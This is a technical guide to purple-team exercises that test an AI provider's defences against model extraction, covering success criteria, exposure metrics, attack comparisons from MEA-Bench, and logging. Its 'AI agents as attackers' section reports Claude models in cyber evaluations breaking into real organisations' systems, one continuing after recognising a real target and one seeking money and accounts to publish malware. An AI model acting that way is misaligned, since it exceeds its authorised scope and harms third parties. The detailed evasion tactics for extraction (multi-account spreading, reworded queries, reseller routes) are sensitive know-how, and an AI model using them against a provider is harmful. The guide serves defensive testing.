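In a covert phase, the blue team may also treat the attack as real, a risk that the open form largely avoids. It may suspend honest customers who resemble the test accounts, or warn other AI companies about a campaign that does not exist. A few people therefore have to know about the test and follow what the blue team is doing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) gives this job to a control team, whose members usually aren't on the blue team but must arrange to be told about its actions. If the blue team has called in the police or other authorities and the control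 team can't stop the escalation, the ECB advises halting the test immediately.

For an extraction exercise, the control team could consist of the sponsor, the exercise lead, a lawyer and one senior person from the account abuse team who can quietly reverse a suspension. The covert phase could be much shorter than CISA's, since a month would cover a campaign as long as the one OpenAI disclosed.

### What the EU rules require

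The European Commission's rules on threat-led testing of financial firms require purple teaming after a covert test. The red team must attack for at least 12 weeks without the blue team's knowledge. The firm then tells the blue team about the test, and both teams must replay their actions within ten weeks of the end of the attack. The control team must also run a purple teaming exercise on topics that both teams jointly choose, based on the weaknesses they found and, where relevant, on anything the covert phase could not test.

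The firm may use purple teaming during the covert phase only in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of damage or disruption to important services, and only if the test cannot otherwise continue and the supervising authority agrees beforehand. The time spent on it counts towards the 12 weeks.

These rules do not require an AI company to test itself for extraction. A provider might still take part as a supplier, because a bank's test can include staff of its outside technology providers. Otherwise, the rules are useful to a model provider mainly for their methods. One of these, catch-and-release, suits extraction particularly well.

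Under catch-and-release, the blue team reports suspicious accounts through a dedicated channel, the red team confirms which ones belong to the test, and the blue team lets those accounts continue. Otherwise, a successful suspension could end the run on the first morning, before the provider can see whether its defences also catch the later stages of the campaign. The ECB warns that the blue team must remove confidential information unrelated to the test. In an extraction exercise, the lead should therefore compare the blue team's list with the test accounts, so that the red team never sees real customers' details.

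The ECB also describes a war game, in which both sides know what the attackers are trying to reach. In an extraction version, the red team could try to collect a set number of answers from the model while the blue team tries to stop it before it gets there. This would be good practice in making decisions under pressure, but it would be a weak test of ordinary monitoring.

### How exercises go wrong

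Some red teams hide their methods because they want to win. In SANS's *Purple Team Interacting Poster Walkthrough*, the red team's goal is to assess the defenders, while the purple team's is to improve them. A red team used to covert work may still treat the exercise as a contest. If it reports that it collected 5,000 answers but not how it varied the prompts, the blue team will know that it lost but not what to fix.

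Orchilles and Piazza report that at several of Piazza's employers, the red team found problems faster than the blue team could fix them, so the backlog grew and relations between the two deteriorated. The exercise lead can prevent some of this by collecting the emulation plan in advance and requiring the red team to hand over its prompts and account list after each run. Sponsors can help by judging the red team on how many gaps the organisation closes rather than on how many queries go undetected, which rewards secrecy.

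Blue teams can also spoil the result by tuning the detector to the attack they have just been shown. The defenders in CISA's assessment were used to catching internal red teams that always used particular methods, and an attacker with different methods got past nearly all of their detections. When they found one of CISA's malicious programs, they wrote rules that uncovered several similar programs but none from the red team's other six toolkits.

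The equivalent in extraction would be a rule that looks for the phrase "expert data analyst" because the red team used it in the morning. That rule would pass when the attack is repeated in the fifth step but fail against the next attacker. The red team should therefore hold back at least one variant with different wording and a different topic, and send it after the blue team has finished tuning. The exercise is still open if the red team explains the variant as soon as the result is in.

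Finally, the participants may find a problem that none of them can fix. CISA found that the organisation's security operations centre could not update its detection rules quickly because responsibility for individual tools was spread over several IT groups. In an extraction exercise, the missing person is most likely to be the engineer who can change the API. For example, the blue team might discover that the logs do not record which conversation a piece of encrypted reasoning came from. Everybody agrees that they should, but the group moves on without repeating the test because nobody present can make the change.

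Before the exercise, the lead should go through the emulation plan and identify who could change each expected defence on the day. That person should attend or be on call, with permission to change it in a test environment if changing the live service is too risky. Some changes will still have to wait for a normal software release. Detection rules that engineers keep as tested code are usually quicker to change than the API itself, so the group can often fix and retest a rule on the day and schedule a later run to test the remaining changes.

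## Setting goals and success criteria

An extraction exercise should test more than whether anyone detects the attack, because a provider can detect an attack after losing most of what it wanted to protect, or miss one that gave the attacker very little. Before the red team sends its first query, the sponsors and the exercise lead should agree on how much loss, delay and harm to customers they will accept, and what they will do if the result is worse.

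### Why detection is too weak a goal

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives examples of both cases. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns, each with 50 accounts sending a total of about 1,640 queries a week, into records of real chatbot use. He then trained a small student model on the answers each campaign would have collected. The detectors typically caught an undisguised campaign in its first week. By then the student had gained 8.8 points on a test of school maths, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 queries. One detector, under a stricter rule that kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took until the third week, when the gain was 12.7 points. If detection were the only success criterion, all of these runs would count as successes.

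The campaigns that evaded every detector improved the student model much less. With 3,000 queries, the best of them produced a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.4 for the undisguised campaign, because the attacker had few questions that were both useful and natural-looking. This result comes from one small student model and one test, and an attacker who forwards real customers' questions would not have this shortage. Still, it shows that a missed attack can harm the provider less than a detected one.

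Sponsors should write down the thresholds in advance, for the same reason that teams write down the defences they expect. Khilar recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments, and 74 of them failed.

Each criterion also needs to be tied to a decision that someone would make if it weren't met. For example, if the criterion is "The analyst on duty can suspend accounts within three hours" and the team misses it because weekend staff lack the authority, the sponsor can give them that authority. "The blue team becomes more aware of extraction" is a poor criterion because there is no useful way to fail it, and nobody would act differently if the team did.

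### Exposure

Exposure, the number of answers the attacker collects, depends on how fast the answers arrive and how long the blue team takes to stop them:

*E* = *r* × (*a* + *b*) + *s* × *c*

- *r* is the number of answers the whole campaign collects per hour.
- *a* is the time in hours from the first query to the alert.
- *b* is the time from the alert until the blue team's action takes effect.
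- *s* is the number of answers per hour that the attacker still collects after the action.
- *c* is how long that remaining traffic continues.

OpenAI's spike of 16,000 requests in two days is about 333 an hour. Suppose the model answered them all, an alert came after 12 hours, and the blue team suspended accounts six hours later, but a fifth of the traffic continued for the remaining 30 hours. Exposure would be about 333 × 18 + 67 × 30, or 8,000 answers. An alert after six hours would have reduced exposure by 1,600 answers. Stopping the surviving accounts at the same time as the others would have reduced it by 2,000, so this provider should improve how it links accounts before it works on a faster detector.

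The period *b* ends when requests start to fail, which may be well after an analyst suspends the accounts. The remaining traffic comes from accounts that escaped suspension and from the attacker's reserve accounts. If the attacker replaces every suspended account immediately, *s* equals *r* and the suspensions have not reduced the traffic.

The formula assumes a steady rate. For a campaign that starts slowly and then surges, the lead should count the answers in the logs and use the formula only to see which delay let the attacker collect the most answers. The rate also affects how long a delay is reasonable. A campaign that collects 20 answers a day will have only 600 after a month, so there is little reason to require an alert within the hour.

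### The share of the capability gap closed

At least one run should also measure what a student model learns from the answers. If *S*₀ is the student's test score before extraction, *S*₁ its score afterwards and *T* the target model's score, the share of the capability gap closed is:

*G* = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / (*T* − *S*₀)

If the target scores 80 and the student's score rises from 50 before extraction to 62 afterwards, the student has closed 12 points of the original 30-point gap, or 40%.

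Subtracting the student's starting score makes a large difference to how effective a defence appears. *DistillGuard* measures a defence by dividing the score of a student trained on defended answers by the score of one trained on undefended answers. If a defence reduced the final score in the example from 62 to 56, this ratio would be 0.90, which makes the defence look weak. But the defence would have halved the student's gain, reducing the gap closed from 40% to 20%.

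The student might also have improved without access to the target. To check, the red team should train a second copy of the same starting model on the same number of freely available examples and give it the same test. If this copy scores 58, only four of the student's 12 points of improvement depended on access to the target. That access then closed (62 − 58) / (80 − 50), or about 13%, of the initial gap between the student and the target.

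One of Khilar's students, which already had some maths ability, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and nothing more from 900. It had learned how to format its answers, which it could have learned from many other sources. The answers in Khilar's campaigns also came from public datasets and recorded chats, so an attacker could have made many of the same gains without querying a live model. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. A comparison with freely available data can understate the target's contribution, because that data may include answers that somebody copied from the target.

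On a test of 400 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the four-point difference between the two students could easily be due to chance. A test of 1,600 questions would halve that error. The lead should choose the questions and the number of training runs beforehand. If the target is only two or three points better than the starting model, the percentage means little and the team should use a harder test.

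### The attacker's cost per useful answer

The cost per useful answer is everything the attacker spends on accounts, API charges and writing questions, divided by the number of answers worth keeping for training. Refusals and wrong answers raise this figure because the attacker pays for them but doesn't keep them.

Some defences work mainly by increasing the number of queries an attacker needs. *Caliber* (2026) describes one for APIs that return confidence scores with their answers. The provider adds noise to the scores while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. An attacker who wants the clean scores then has to average the results of several queries on the same input. If the noise is independent each time, averaging four queries halves the typical error.

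Honest customers may also have to pay more, because when a provider degrades its answers to hinder training, customers who get a wrong answer will try again. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* therefore proposes allowing the attacker as many queries per question as an honest customer would need, on average, to get a correct answer. With 5,000 questions and an average of 1.4 tries, the query budget would be 7,000. In its tests of antidistillation sampling at the stronger settings, attackers who had this allowance and did some simple cleaning of the answers recovered nearly all of the student model's lost accuracy. A provider that gave its red team only one try per question would have overrated the defence.

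Whether a higher extraction cost deters an attacker depends on the cost of the alternatives. *DistillGuard* puts the cost of a few thousand queries at tens of dollars, or roughly a cent each. If a specialist would charge $5 to write a comparable answer, a defence that raises the cost of extraction tenfold still leaves it fifty times cheaper. The threshold should therefore be based on the price of the attacker's next-best option.

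### False alarms and ordinary customers

The limit on false alarms should be a number of cases per week, based on the time analysts have. Two analysts who can each spend ten hours a week on extraction alerts, at half an hour per case, can handle 40 cases a week. A limit set as a small percentage may allow far more than that at a large provider. Khilar advises providers to budget for about twice the false alarm rate they set.

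The success criteria should limit wrongful restrictions on customers separately from false alarms, because a false alarm harms a customer only if somebody acts on it. The limit should cover how long a restriction lasts and who is affected, since ten minutes without service is a nuisance to a hobbyist but may be dangerous for a hospital.

The ordinary traffic in the exercise has to include customers who resemble attackers, such as those with permission to distil the model. Khilar found that groups of accounts running a standard maths benchmark set off one detector in about 80% of weeks. If the exercise leaves out such customers, it will underestimate how many customers the defences would wrongly restrict in practice.

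Modifying responses can harm customers without restricting anyone. *DistillGuard* measures this harm as one minus the ratio of the target's score with the defence to its score without it. If the defence lowers the target's score from 80 to 76, the loss is 5%.

### How the criteria conflict

Improving one result often worsens another. A more sensitive detector alerts analysts sooner but also raises more false alarms. If a second person has to approve each suspension, fewer honest customers will lose access, but the attacker will keep collecting answers during the wait, at 333 an hour if the rate matches OpenAI's spike.

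Being cautious about whom to suspend can also leave attackers active. When one of Khilar's detectors flagged a group of accounts, at least 94% of the accounts in it belonged to the campaign, but the group held only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. A blue team that suspended only the flagged accounts would restrict very few honest customers but leave most of the campaign running. Suspending similar accounts as well would reduce exposure to extraction but put more honest customers at risk of suspension.

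The sponsors have to settle these conflicts in advance, because each team is likely to favour the criterion it is responsible for. Customer support will want fewer suspensions, the detector's engineers will want earlier alerts, and both will have a reasonable case.

### Why a single score misleads

Defences have different purposes, so a measure that suits one may be uninformative for another. Liu and colleagues use separate measures for the four kinds of defence they test and give no overall score. The following table adapts their approach to a purple team exercise and adds account suspension.

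| Defence | Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Query detector | Recognise extraction traffic | True and false positive rates, time to alert |
| Account suspension | Stop the supply of answers | Exposure after the alert, customers wrongly restricted |
| Answers altered to hinder training | Reduce what a student learns | Gap closed with and without the defence, loss of quality for customers |
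| Answers carrying a traceable signal | Link a suspect model to the target | Students correctly identified, unrelated models wrongly accused |
| Probe questions for a suspect model | Link a suspect model to the target | How well the results separate extracted students from unrelated models |

A traceable signal can work perfectly without reducing how much the student learns. If the attacker rewrites the answers to remove the signal, the team needs to measure both the signal and what the student learned, because the rewriting may also damage the training data. Liu and colleagues add the useful condition that rewriting counts as evasion only if, before any rewriting, a student trained on the marked answers had a higher detector score than one trained on unmarked answers, since otherwise there was no signal to remove.

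*DistillGuard* shows how an average can mislead. When the step-by-step reasoning was removed from answers, the student model trained on them scored only 46% as high in maths as one trained on the full answers, but it was no worse at coding. Across maths, coding and conversation, its relative score averaged about 80%. Based on that average, a company selling a maths tutor might reject this defence as too weak, while a company selling a coding assistant might adopt it and gain nothing.

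When scores are averaged, a success on one criterion can also offset a failure on another. A fast alert does not make up for a hospital losing access, so each criterion should pass or fail separately.

### Testing attack and defence together

In the position paper *Benchmarking unauthorized distillation should be attack-defense co-evaluation under API constraints* (June 2026), Kurmanji, Au and colleagues argue for testing attacks and defences together. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper proposes separating four parts of the problem under the limits of an API: actively acquiring answers, training on a fixed set of them, detecting the attack and intervening. The paper does not implement its proposed benchmark, so support for it has to come from other work.

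That work suggests that testing one side alone can understate or overstate the danger. A weak attacker makes a defence look too good. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, changing only the query budget moved the estimated damage to the student's accuracy from about 40% to a few percent. An attacker without limits makes the danger look too great, because restrictions on deployed models can make attacks with huge query budgets infeasible, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out. A red team avoids overstating the danger if it is subject to the provider's real rate limits and account checks, and avoids understating it if it may also change its methods when the defence changes.

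Testing everything together makes the cause of a result harder to find, which is a good reason to record the four parts separately. Suppose the student scores 62 without defences and 54 with them. The blue team may have stopped the attack after 4,000 answers, or the student may have learned less from the modified answers. To check, the red team can train another student on 4,000 unmodified answers. If that student also scores 54, the modification probably contributed little.

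This takes extra training runs, which a small provider may not afford. Such a provider could measure only how many answers the red team acquires and what happens after the alert, and leave training for a later exercise. The results apply only to the API as it was during the exercise, so the provider should repeat the relevant runs when it adds a feature or changes what the API returns.

### A sample criteria sheet

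The sheet below is for an invented provider whose exercise imitates OpenAI's spike at full size, with 16,000 queries over two days. In earlier trials, student models trained on 4,000 answers closed 8% of the capability gap beyond free data, and those trained on 16,000 closed 20%. The sponsor will accept up to 10%, so the exposure limit is 4,000 answers, or 12 hours at the full rate. These thresholds are illustrative, and another provider would need to work out its own.

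| Criterion | Threshold | Reason | If the result is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to alert | 8 hours | Leaves time to act within the exposure limit | Engineers change the detector and the red team repeats the run |
| Time from alert to effective action | 3 hours, including weekends | Together with the alert, uses 11 of the 12 hours | The sponsor gives duty staff authority to suspend accounts |
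| Total exposure | 4,000 answers | Leaves about 333 answers for surviving accounts | The account abuse team improves how it links accounts |
| Gap closed beyond free data | 10% on each skill tested | The sponsor judges that a larger gain would help a competitor | The provider lowers the exposure limit or tests response modification for that skill |
| Attacker's cost per useful answer | At least $5 | A specialist would charge about this much | The provider stops counting cost as a deterrent |
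| False alerts | 30 a week | Analysts can handle 40 cases and need time for genuine ones | The detector stays in testing until engineers reduce the number |
| Customers wrongly restricted | 2, for no more than an hour each, and no hospitals | Support staff can contact two customers within the hour | A person must approve every suspension |
| Loss of answer quality | 1% | Customers pay for accuracy | The provider switches off response modification |

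The cost criterion will probably not be met, but it is still worth including because a failure would keep the provider from justifying a defence by claiming that it makes extraction expensive. Some of the decisions also conflict. For example, requiring approval for every suspension could push the time to action above three hours, and the sponsor would then have to choose between a higher exposure limit and more staff on duty.

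In a run one hundredth this size, the time limits stay the same and the exposure limit falls to 40 answers. The capability threshold then has to rely on the earlier trials, since 40 answers are unlikely to show how much a student model could learn from the full campaign.

The sponsor should approve the sheet before the red team starts. If a threshold proves unworkable during the exercise, the lead can change it for later runs but should judge completed runs by the original threshold.

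## Preparing and running the extraction attempts

The red team can send its queries to a staging copy, which is a private duplicate of the service. It can also add them to a recording of past traffic, or send them from marked test accounts in the live service. No single setting tests everything, so a provider with enough time should use all three, starting with the staging copy because mistakes do the least harm there.

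### What each setting shows

A staging copy is a good place to run attacks that might break something and to test fixes before they reach customers. For example, the red team can check whether the API rejects reasoning data from another conversation and whether the logs record the attempt. But a staging copy has no ordinary customers, so the blue team can't measure false alarms there. It may also lack payment checks and reseller routes.

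The team can insert attack queries into logs of real use and run the detector on the combined traffic. Liu and colleagues did this in their detector study, using windows of 1,500 queries in which extraction queries made up 5% (75 queries), 10%, 25% or 50%. They also kept a fifth of the ordinary queries out of calibration and used that fifth to count false alarms. A provider can copy this design and rerun it overnight with a different mixture.

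Replaying recorded traffic cannot test what happens after an alert, because there are no live accounts to suspend and the attacker cannot react. The extraction queries inserted into the recording need realistic timestamps and account details if the detector uses them. An old recording may also contain real extraction that nobody noticed, which would make a correct alert look like a false alarm. An analyst should therefore review the traffic behind each apparent false alarm before counting it as one.

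Using live accounts tests the whole response, from the first query to the suspension, including whether anyone is on duty. The main technical risk is that marking an account as a test changes how the system treats it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking and logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to Claude this way over eleven months. If a red team's accounts carried a similar flag, the detector might not run at all, and the blue team could spend a week trying to fix it.

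The exercise lead should keep the list of test accounts outside the production systems. Before the run, the lead should send the same harmless query from a test account and an ordinary paid account, then check that both queries passed through the same defences and left the same kind of record.

### Permission, limits and deletion

Extraction research says little about how to run a test safely inside a company, so most of the following advice adapts ordinary security practice.

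The sponsor should sign a document that names the target models, test accounts, dates, query budget and people who can stop the exercise. The model's owner must give permission. A company whose product runs on another laboratory's model cannot authorise its own staff to distil that model, although it can test its own account checks with a dummy model. Cloud resellers must agree to any test on their platforms. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that the code for MEA-Bench, their October 2026 benchmark of extraction attacks and defences, gives nobody permission to extract a model, and that its users must follow licences, service terms and the law.

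DistillGuard estimates a cost of roughly a cent per query, so 16,000 queries would cost about $160. Long answers cost more, and a faulty script that keeps retrying could cost far more. The lead should set a hard spending limit on the test accounts themselves, slightly above the planned amount. If the limit is too low, it will end the attack early, and the result will look like a successful defence.

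The red team does not need to see customers' prompts. Someone who already has access to the logs can insert the attack queries, and the red team can take its questions from public collections. In MEA-Bench, 80% of the 100,000 questions came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations, and the rest came from eleven question sets on subjects such as maths and science. Legal staff should still check such collections, since public conversations can contain personal details.

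A real campaign, like the one OpenAI faced in July, may be under way during the exercise. The lead should compare suspicious accounts with the test list every day, and the blue team should treat any not on the list as real. The query text should not contain a test marker, because an analyst or a detector could learn to look for it.

The lead should stop the run if:

- the defences restrict more real customers than the criteria sheet allows;
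- the test accounts send queries that the red team cannot explain;
- the queries or spending reach their limit;
- the red team's software contacts a system outside the agreed list;
- the live service slows down because of the exercise; or
- the blue team needs its staff for a real attack.

If a test account is suspended, the suspension counts as a result and the run continues as the emulation plan directs. Before the run, the lead should rehearse stopping it by revoking every test account's access and timing how long it takes for the answers to stop.

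OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model can acquire the target's advanced capabilities but not its safeguards. The team should therefore keep the student on a machine with no public access and extract a harmless skill, such as school maths, unless the exercise needs a dangerous one.

In MEA-Bench, training produced an adapter, a set of parameters added to an existing model. An adapter is small enough that someone could copy it to a laptop and forget about it, so the permission document should set a date for deleting adapters, intermediate versions, collected answers and backups. The team can keep the questions, settings and scores, which are enough to repeat the training for a later test. If the blue team wants to check the student for a traceable signal, it has to do so before the deletion date.

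### AI agents as attackers

The red team may use an AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions by itself, to write queries and react to blocks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) shows how such a test can go wrong. In hacking exercises run with an outside partner, Irregular, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

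In one incident, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

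Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real, whereas the research model stopped. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three uncontrolled cases. A red team should not depend on an agent to notice that it has left the test environment.

An extraction agent could make mistakes similar to those in these exercises, although they did not involve extraction. If told to collect as many answers as possible, it might try to open more accounts or send its questions to another company's model. Mythos 5 did something similar when it needed an account to publish its package. Opening the account required an email address, and getting the address required a phone number, so it tried to obtain money for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that worked.

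Network controls should therefore let the agent reach only the target and the tools it needs, and someone should confirm from the agent's own machine that it can't reach any other address. The lead should issue all the accounts. The prompt should state what is in and out of scope, which Anthropic thinks would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A person should also watch the logs during the run. Anthropic found the breaches only by reviewing 141,006 old runs, six of which contained them, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found the first signs.

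### Four attempts, from easy to hard

The red team should begin with one account and templated queries, such as variations of the data analyst prompt that Anthropic published. In the detector study by Liu and colleagues, attacks based on templates or a narrow subject were easier to detect than some attacks built from Wikipedia text, which was close in meaning to ordinary requests. If the templated queries raise no alert, the blue team should find out why before the red team tries anything harder.

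The second attempt uses the same account, query rate and number of queries, but switches to varied, natural-looking questions to test how much the alert depended on the wording.

In the third attempt, the red team spreads the queries over many accounts at low volume, for instance by sending ten from each of 100 accounts instead of 1,000 from one over the same period. It should start with the templated queries. If the blue team caught these from one account but misses them from 100, it is probably failing to group the accounts. The red team can then try natural-looking queries from 100 accounts, but it will learn little from this if the blue team already missed them from one.

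In the final attempt, the attacker adapts after each block, as the companies named by NSA, CISA and FBI did when they switched routes. A red team can imitate this by choosing from a list of changes agreed in advance, such as different wording, a reserve account, an older model or access through a reseller. It should base each choice only on what a customer would see, such as an error message, a suspended account or worse answers. In an open exercise, the original red team has already seen the blue team's screens, so someone who hasn't should make these choices.

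The lead should limit the number of rounds and record how many answers the attacker collects in each. Suppose the attacker collects 600 answers before the first block, 500 before the second and 550 before the third. The blue team is then catching each version of the attack without making the next one much harder, and a determined attacker could continue.

Automation makes adaptive attacks easier to repeat. OpenAI used automated attackers to try to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The model changed along with the safeguards, so these figures do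 not show how much the safeguards contributed to the drop. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that the attacks came from six attacker models. A red team with several attackers should report the best result as well as the average, because a real adversary would keep using whichever one worked.

### Logging every query

The red team's log is the record against which the lead checks the blue team's findings. For each query, it should contain:

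- the time, the account, the route and the exact version of the target model;
- the full text of the query and the answer;
- whether the model answered, refused or returned an error;
- the length and cost of the answer;
- the attempt it belongs to and, for a follow-up question, the query that led to it; and
- the request number that the API assigned, if there is one.

Suppose the red team sent 1,000 queries and the blue team attributed 900 requests to the attack. If 820 of those 900 appear in the red team's log, the blue team found 82% of the attack and wrongly included 80 customer requests. Without the log, the blue team would know only that it had found 900 suspicious requests.

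The lead should also compare this log with the provider's own. If a query appears only in the red team's log, it may never have arrived, or the provider may have failed to record it. One that appears only in the provider's log may be an automatic retry or a sign that somebody else is using a test account. Retries and follow-up questions count towards the query budget if they reach the target. When the red team withholds some details from the blue team, the lead should keep the log from them until they have submitted their findings.

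### How MEA-Bench compared six attacks

MEA-Bench is useful for choosing an attack because Liu and colleagues gave all six the same target, starting student, tests and, in the main comparison, budget of 1,000 queries. Both Llama models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student, already followed instructions. The attacks differed in how they chose their questions and how they used the answers:

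- SeqKD took questions from the fixed pool and trained the student directly on the target's answers.
- Model Leeching put the pool's questions into templates and kept only the parsed answer text.
- QEDKS expanded three seed questions into 498 templated questions and 499 follow-ups, then trained on the full answers.
- SODA began with the student from SeqKD and trained it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
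- LoRD had the student produce candidate answers during training and repeatedly compared them in pairs, using the target's answers as a guide.
- GAD trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the target's, and trained the student to fool it.

The researchers measured accuracy on six public tests. The table gives the average and the results for MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths). They measured fidelity by comparing the student's and target's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts. A fidelity score near zero means the answers are about as similar as unrelated text would be.

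| Attack | Average accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 58.47% | 85.06% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 58.64% | 84.84% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 63.35% | 77.48% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 58.52% | 84.08% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 46.40% | 84.46% | 0.289 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 35.10% | 86.05% | 0.148 |

More elaborate training did not reliably help. SODA's extra stage added 0.02 points to SeqKD's average, and LoRD and GAD did worse than plain training on the answers. More than half of the four-word sequences in a GAD answer repeated earlier ones. But GAD had the best maths score, and its low average came largely from MMLU, so the provider of a maths tutor could rank these attacks differently from the provider of a general assistant.

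For four of the attacks, the researchers also varied the query budget:

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.139 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | −0.009 |

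The student probably had little to learn from the attacks on these tests, which would explain why 100 stolen answers appear as useful as 10,000. SeqKD's settings updated the student once for every 32 answers or more, so 100 answers gave it at most four updates. All four students trained on 100 answers also had nearly the same fidelity, even though Model Leeching's student trained on much shorter text. They were probably all still close to the original Llama model. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the untrained student or the target, so nobody can calculate how much of the capability gap between them any attack closed.

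The losses at 10,000 queries may also come from the training settings, which the researchers did not adjust for each budget. SeqKD's student became far more repetitive at that budget, and a real attacker would notice this and change the settings. But Khilar's small student gained 15.9 points in maths from 10,000 queries, so a larger budget can matter a great deal when the student starts out weak.

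### Choosing the attack and the budget

For a first exercise, the red team should use SeqKD, which trains a model directly on the target's answers. It did about as well as any other method in MEA-Bench and is among the simplest to run. LoRD or GAD might do better with other settings, but a company that has never tested its defences has more urgent things to find out.

When the blue team is testing a query detector, the choice of questions matters more than the choice of training method. SeqKD, SODA, LoRD and GAD all took the same questions from the same pool, so a detector that reads only the queries cannot tell them apart. Running all four would quadruple the work without testing the detector any further. The red team should compare pool questions with templated ones, because two of MEA-Bench's three detectors recognised the templated questions of QEDKS but almost never the pool questions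 of SeqKD. Comparing training methods becomes useful when the provider modifies its answers, since a change that hampers one method may have little effect on another.

To study several budgets, the red team can collect answers once for the largest budget and train separate students on the first 100 answers, the first 1,000 and so on. MEA-Bench's fixed pool worked this way, with each smaller set of questions contained in the larger ones. One of the budgets should equal the exposure limit in the criteria sheet.

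The red team should also repeat the training with different random seeds. MEA-Bench used one fixed seed, so a planner can't tell from the 0.07-point difference between its top three attacks which is best.

### When to train a student

A provider that modifies its answers needs three students, one trained on free data, one on unmodified answers and one on modified answers. Training each one three times takes nine runs for a single budget and 27 for three budgets.

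This is worth doing before the sponsor sets an exposure limit, because otherwise the limit is a guess. It is also worth doing when the provider releases a much stronger model, returns a new kind of information through the API, or wants to know whether response modification works. A provider that cannot afford this can train one student at the proposed exposure limit and another on free data, and use the difference between them as a rough estimate.

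Counting the collected answers is enough when the exercise tests an alert, a suspension or a fix to either. For example, if engineers change only how the detector groups accounts, each answer is as useful for training as before, so training a second student model would provide no new information.

The count should reflect what the attacker wants, so it should exclude refusals and errors. Anthropic reports that some attackers collect new tasks for training. In that case, a reply containing 20 usable tasks should count as 20. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes attackers who ask a model to explain how it grades other answers, including how it identifies errors and weighs different factors. Such a reply can teach a student model more than a score alone.

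Hidden reasoning varies in length, so it is better to count tokens than answers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic measured its new defences this way and claimed that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The token count is a useful measure of exposure, but it does not show how much the missing tokens would have improved a student model.

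An internal experiment at OpenAI shows why it is hard to guess how much hidden reasoning would help an attacker. The company trained two copies of the same starting model on another model's coding and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning and the other saw the summaries that users normally get. OKDiario reports that the copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better after the first stage of training. After further training, it led only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the copy trained on summaries did better. A provider that wants to measure how much its own hidden reasoning would help an attacker would have to train a model on each kind of data and test both at several levels of computing power.

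## Testing whether the attack is detected

A provider can miss an attack because its detector is too weak or because it never stored the data the detector needs. The exercise lead should check the stored data first, since no change to the detector can make up for missing data.

### The records a detector needs

The table below lists the signals Anthropic used to link accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, along with the inputs of published detectors. The checks adapt ordinary engineering practice to extraction, and nobody has published a test of them.

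| Record | What it makes possible | Check during the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Query text, or an embedding of it | Comparing topics and finding repeated prompts | Retrieve several long red team queries and confirm that none is cut short |
| Account and API key | Counting queries per account | Send from two keys of one test account and confirm that both lead to it |
| Payment and sign-up details | Finding accounts that share a card or opened together | Give five test accounts the same card, name one and ask for the rest |
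| Network address and client details | Finding accounts that use the same machines or software | Send from two known addresses and look for both |
| Time of arrival, end of generation and end of delivery | Seeing whether accounts take turns | Compare the times with the red team's clock |
| Reseller, and the reseller's own customer number | Telling one customer of a reseller from another | Buy access as two customers and see whether the provider can separate them |

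An embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model produces from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Some providers may prefer to store embeddings instead of text because staff can't casually read customers' prompts in them. But an analyst can't read them either, so can't use them to tell whether an alert is genuine. If engineers later replace the embedding model, they can also no longer compare old queries with new ones. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for a few weeks and the embeddings for longer.

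Detectors differ in how much traffic history they need. A monitor built by Khilar compares each week's traffic with that of the previous four weeks. One version sets its threshold from the eight preceding weeks, each of which needs its own four-week comparison, so it requires twelve weeks of history. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days could not run this version.

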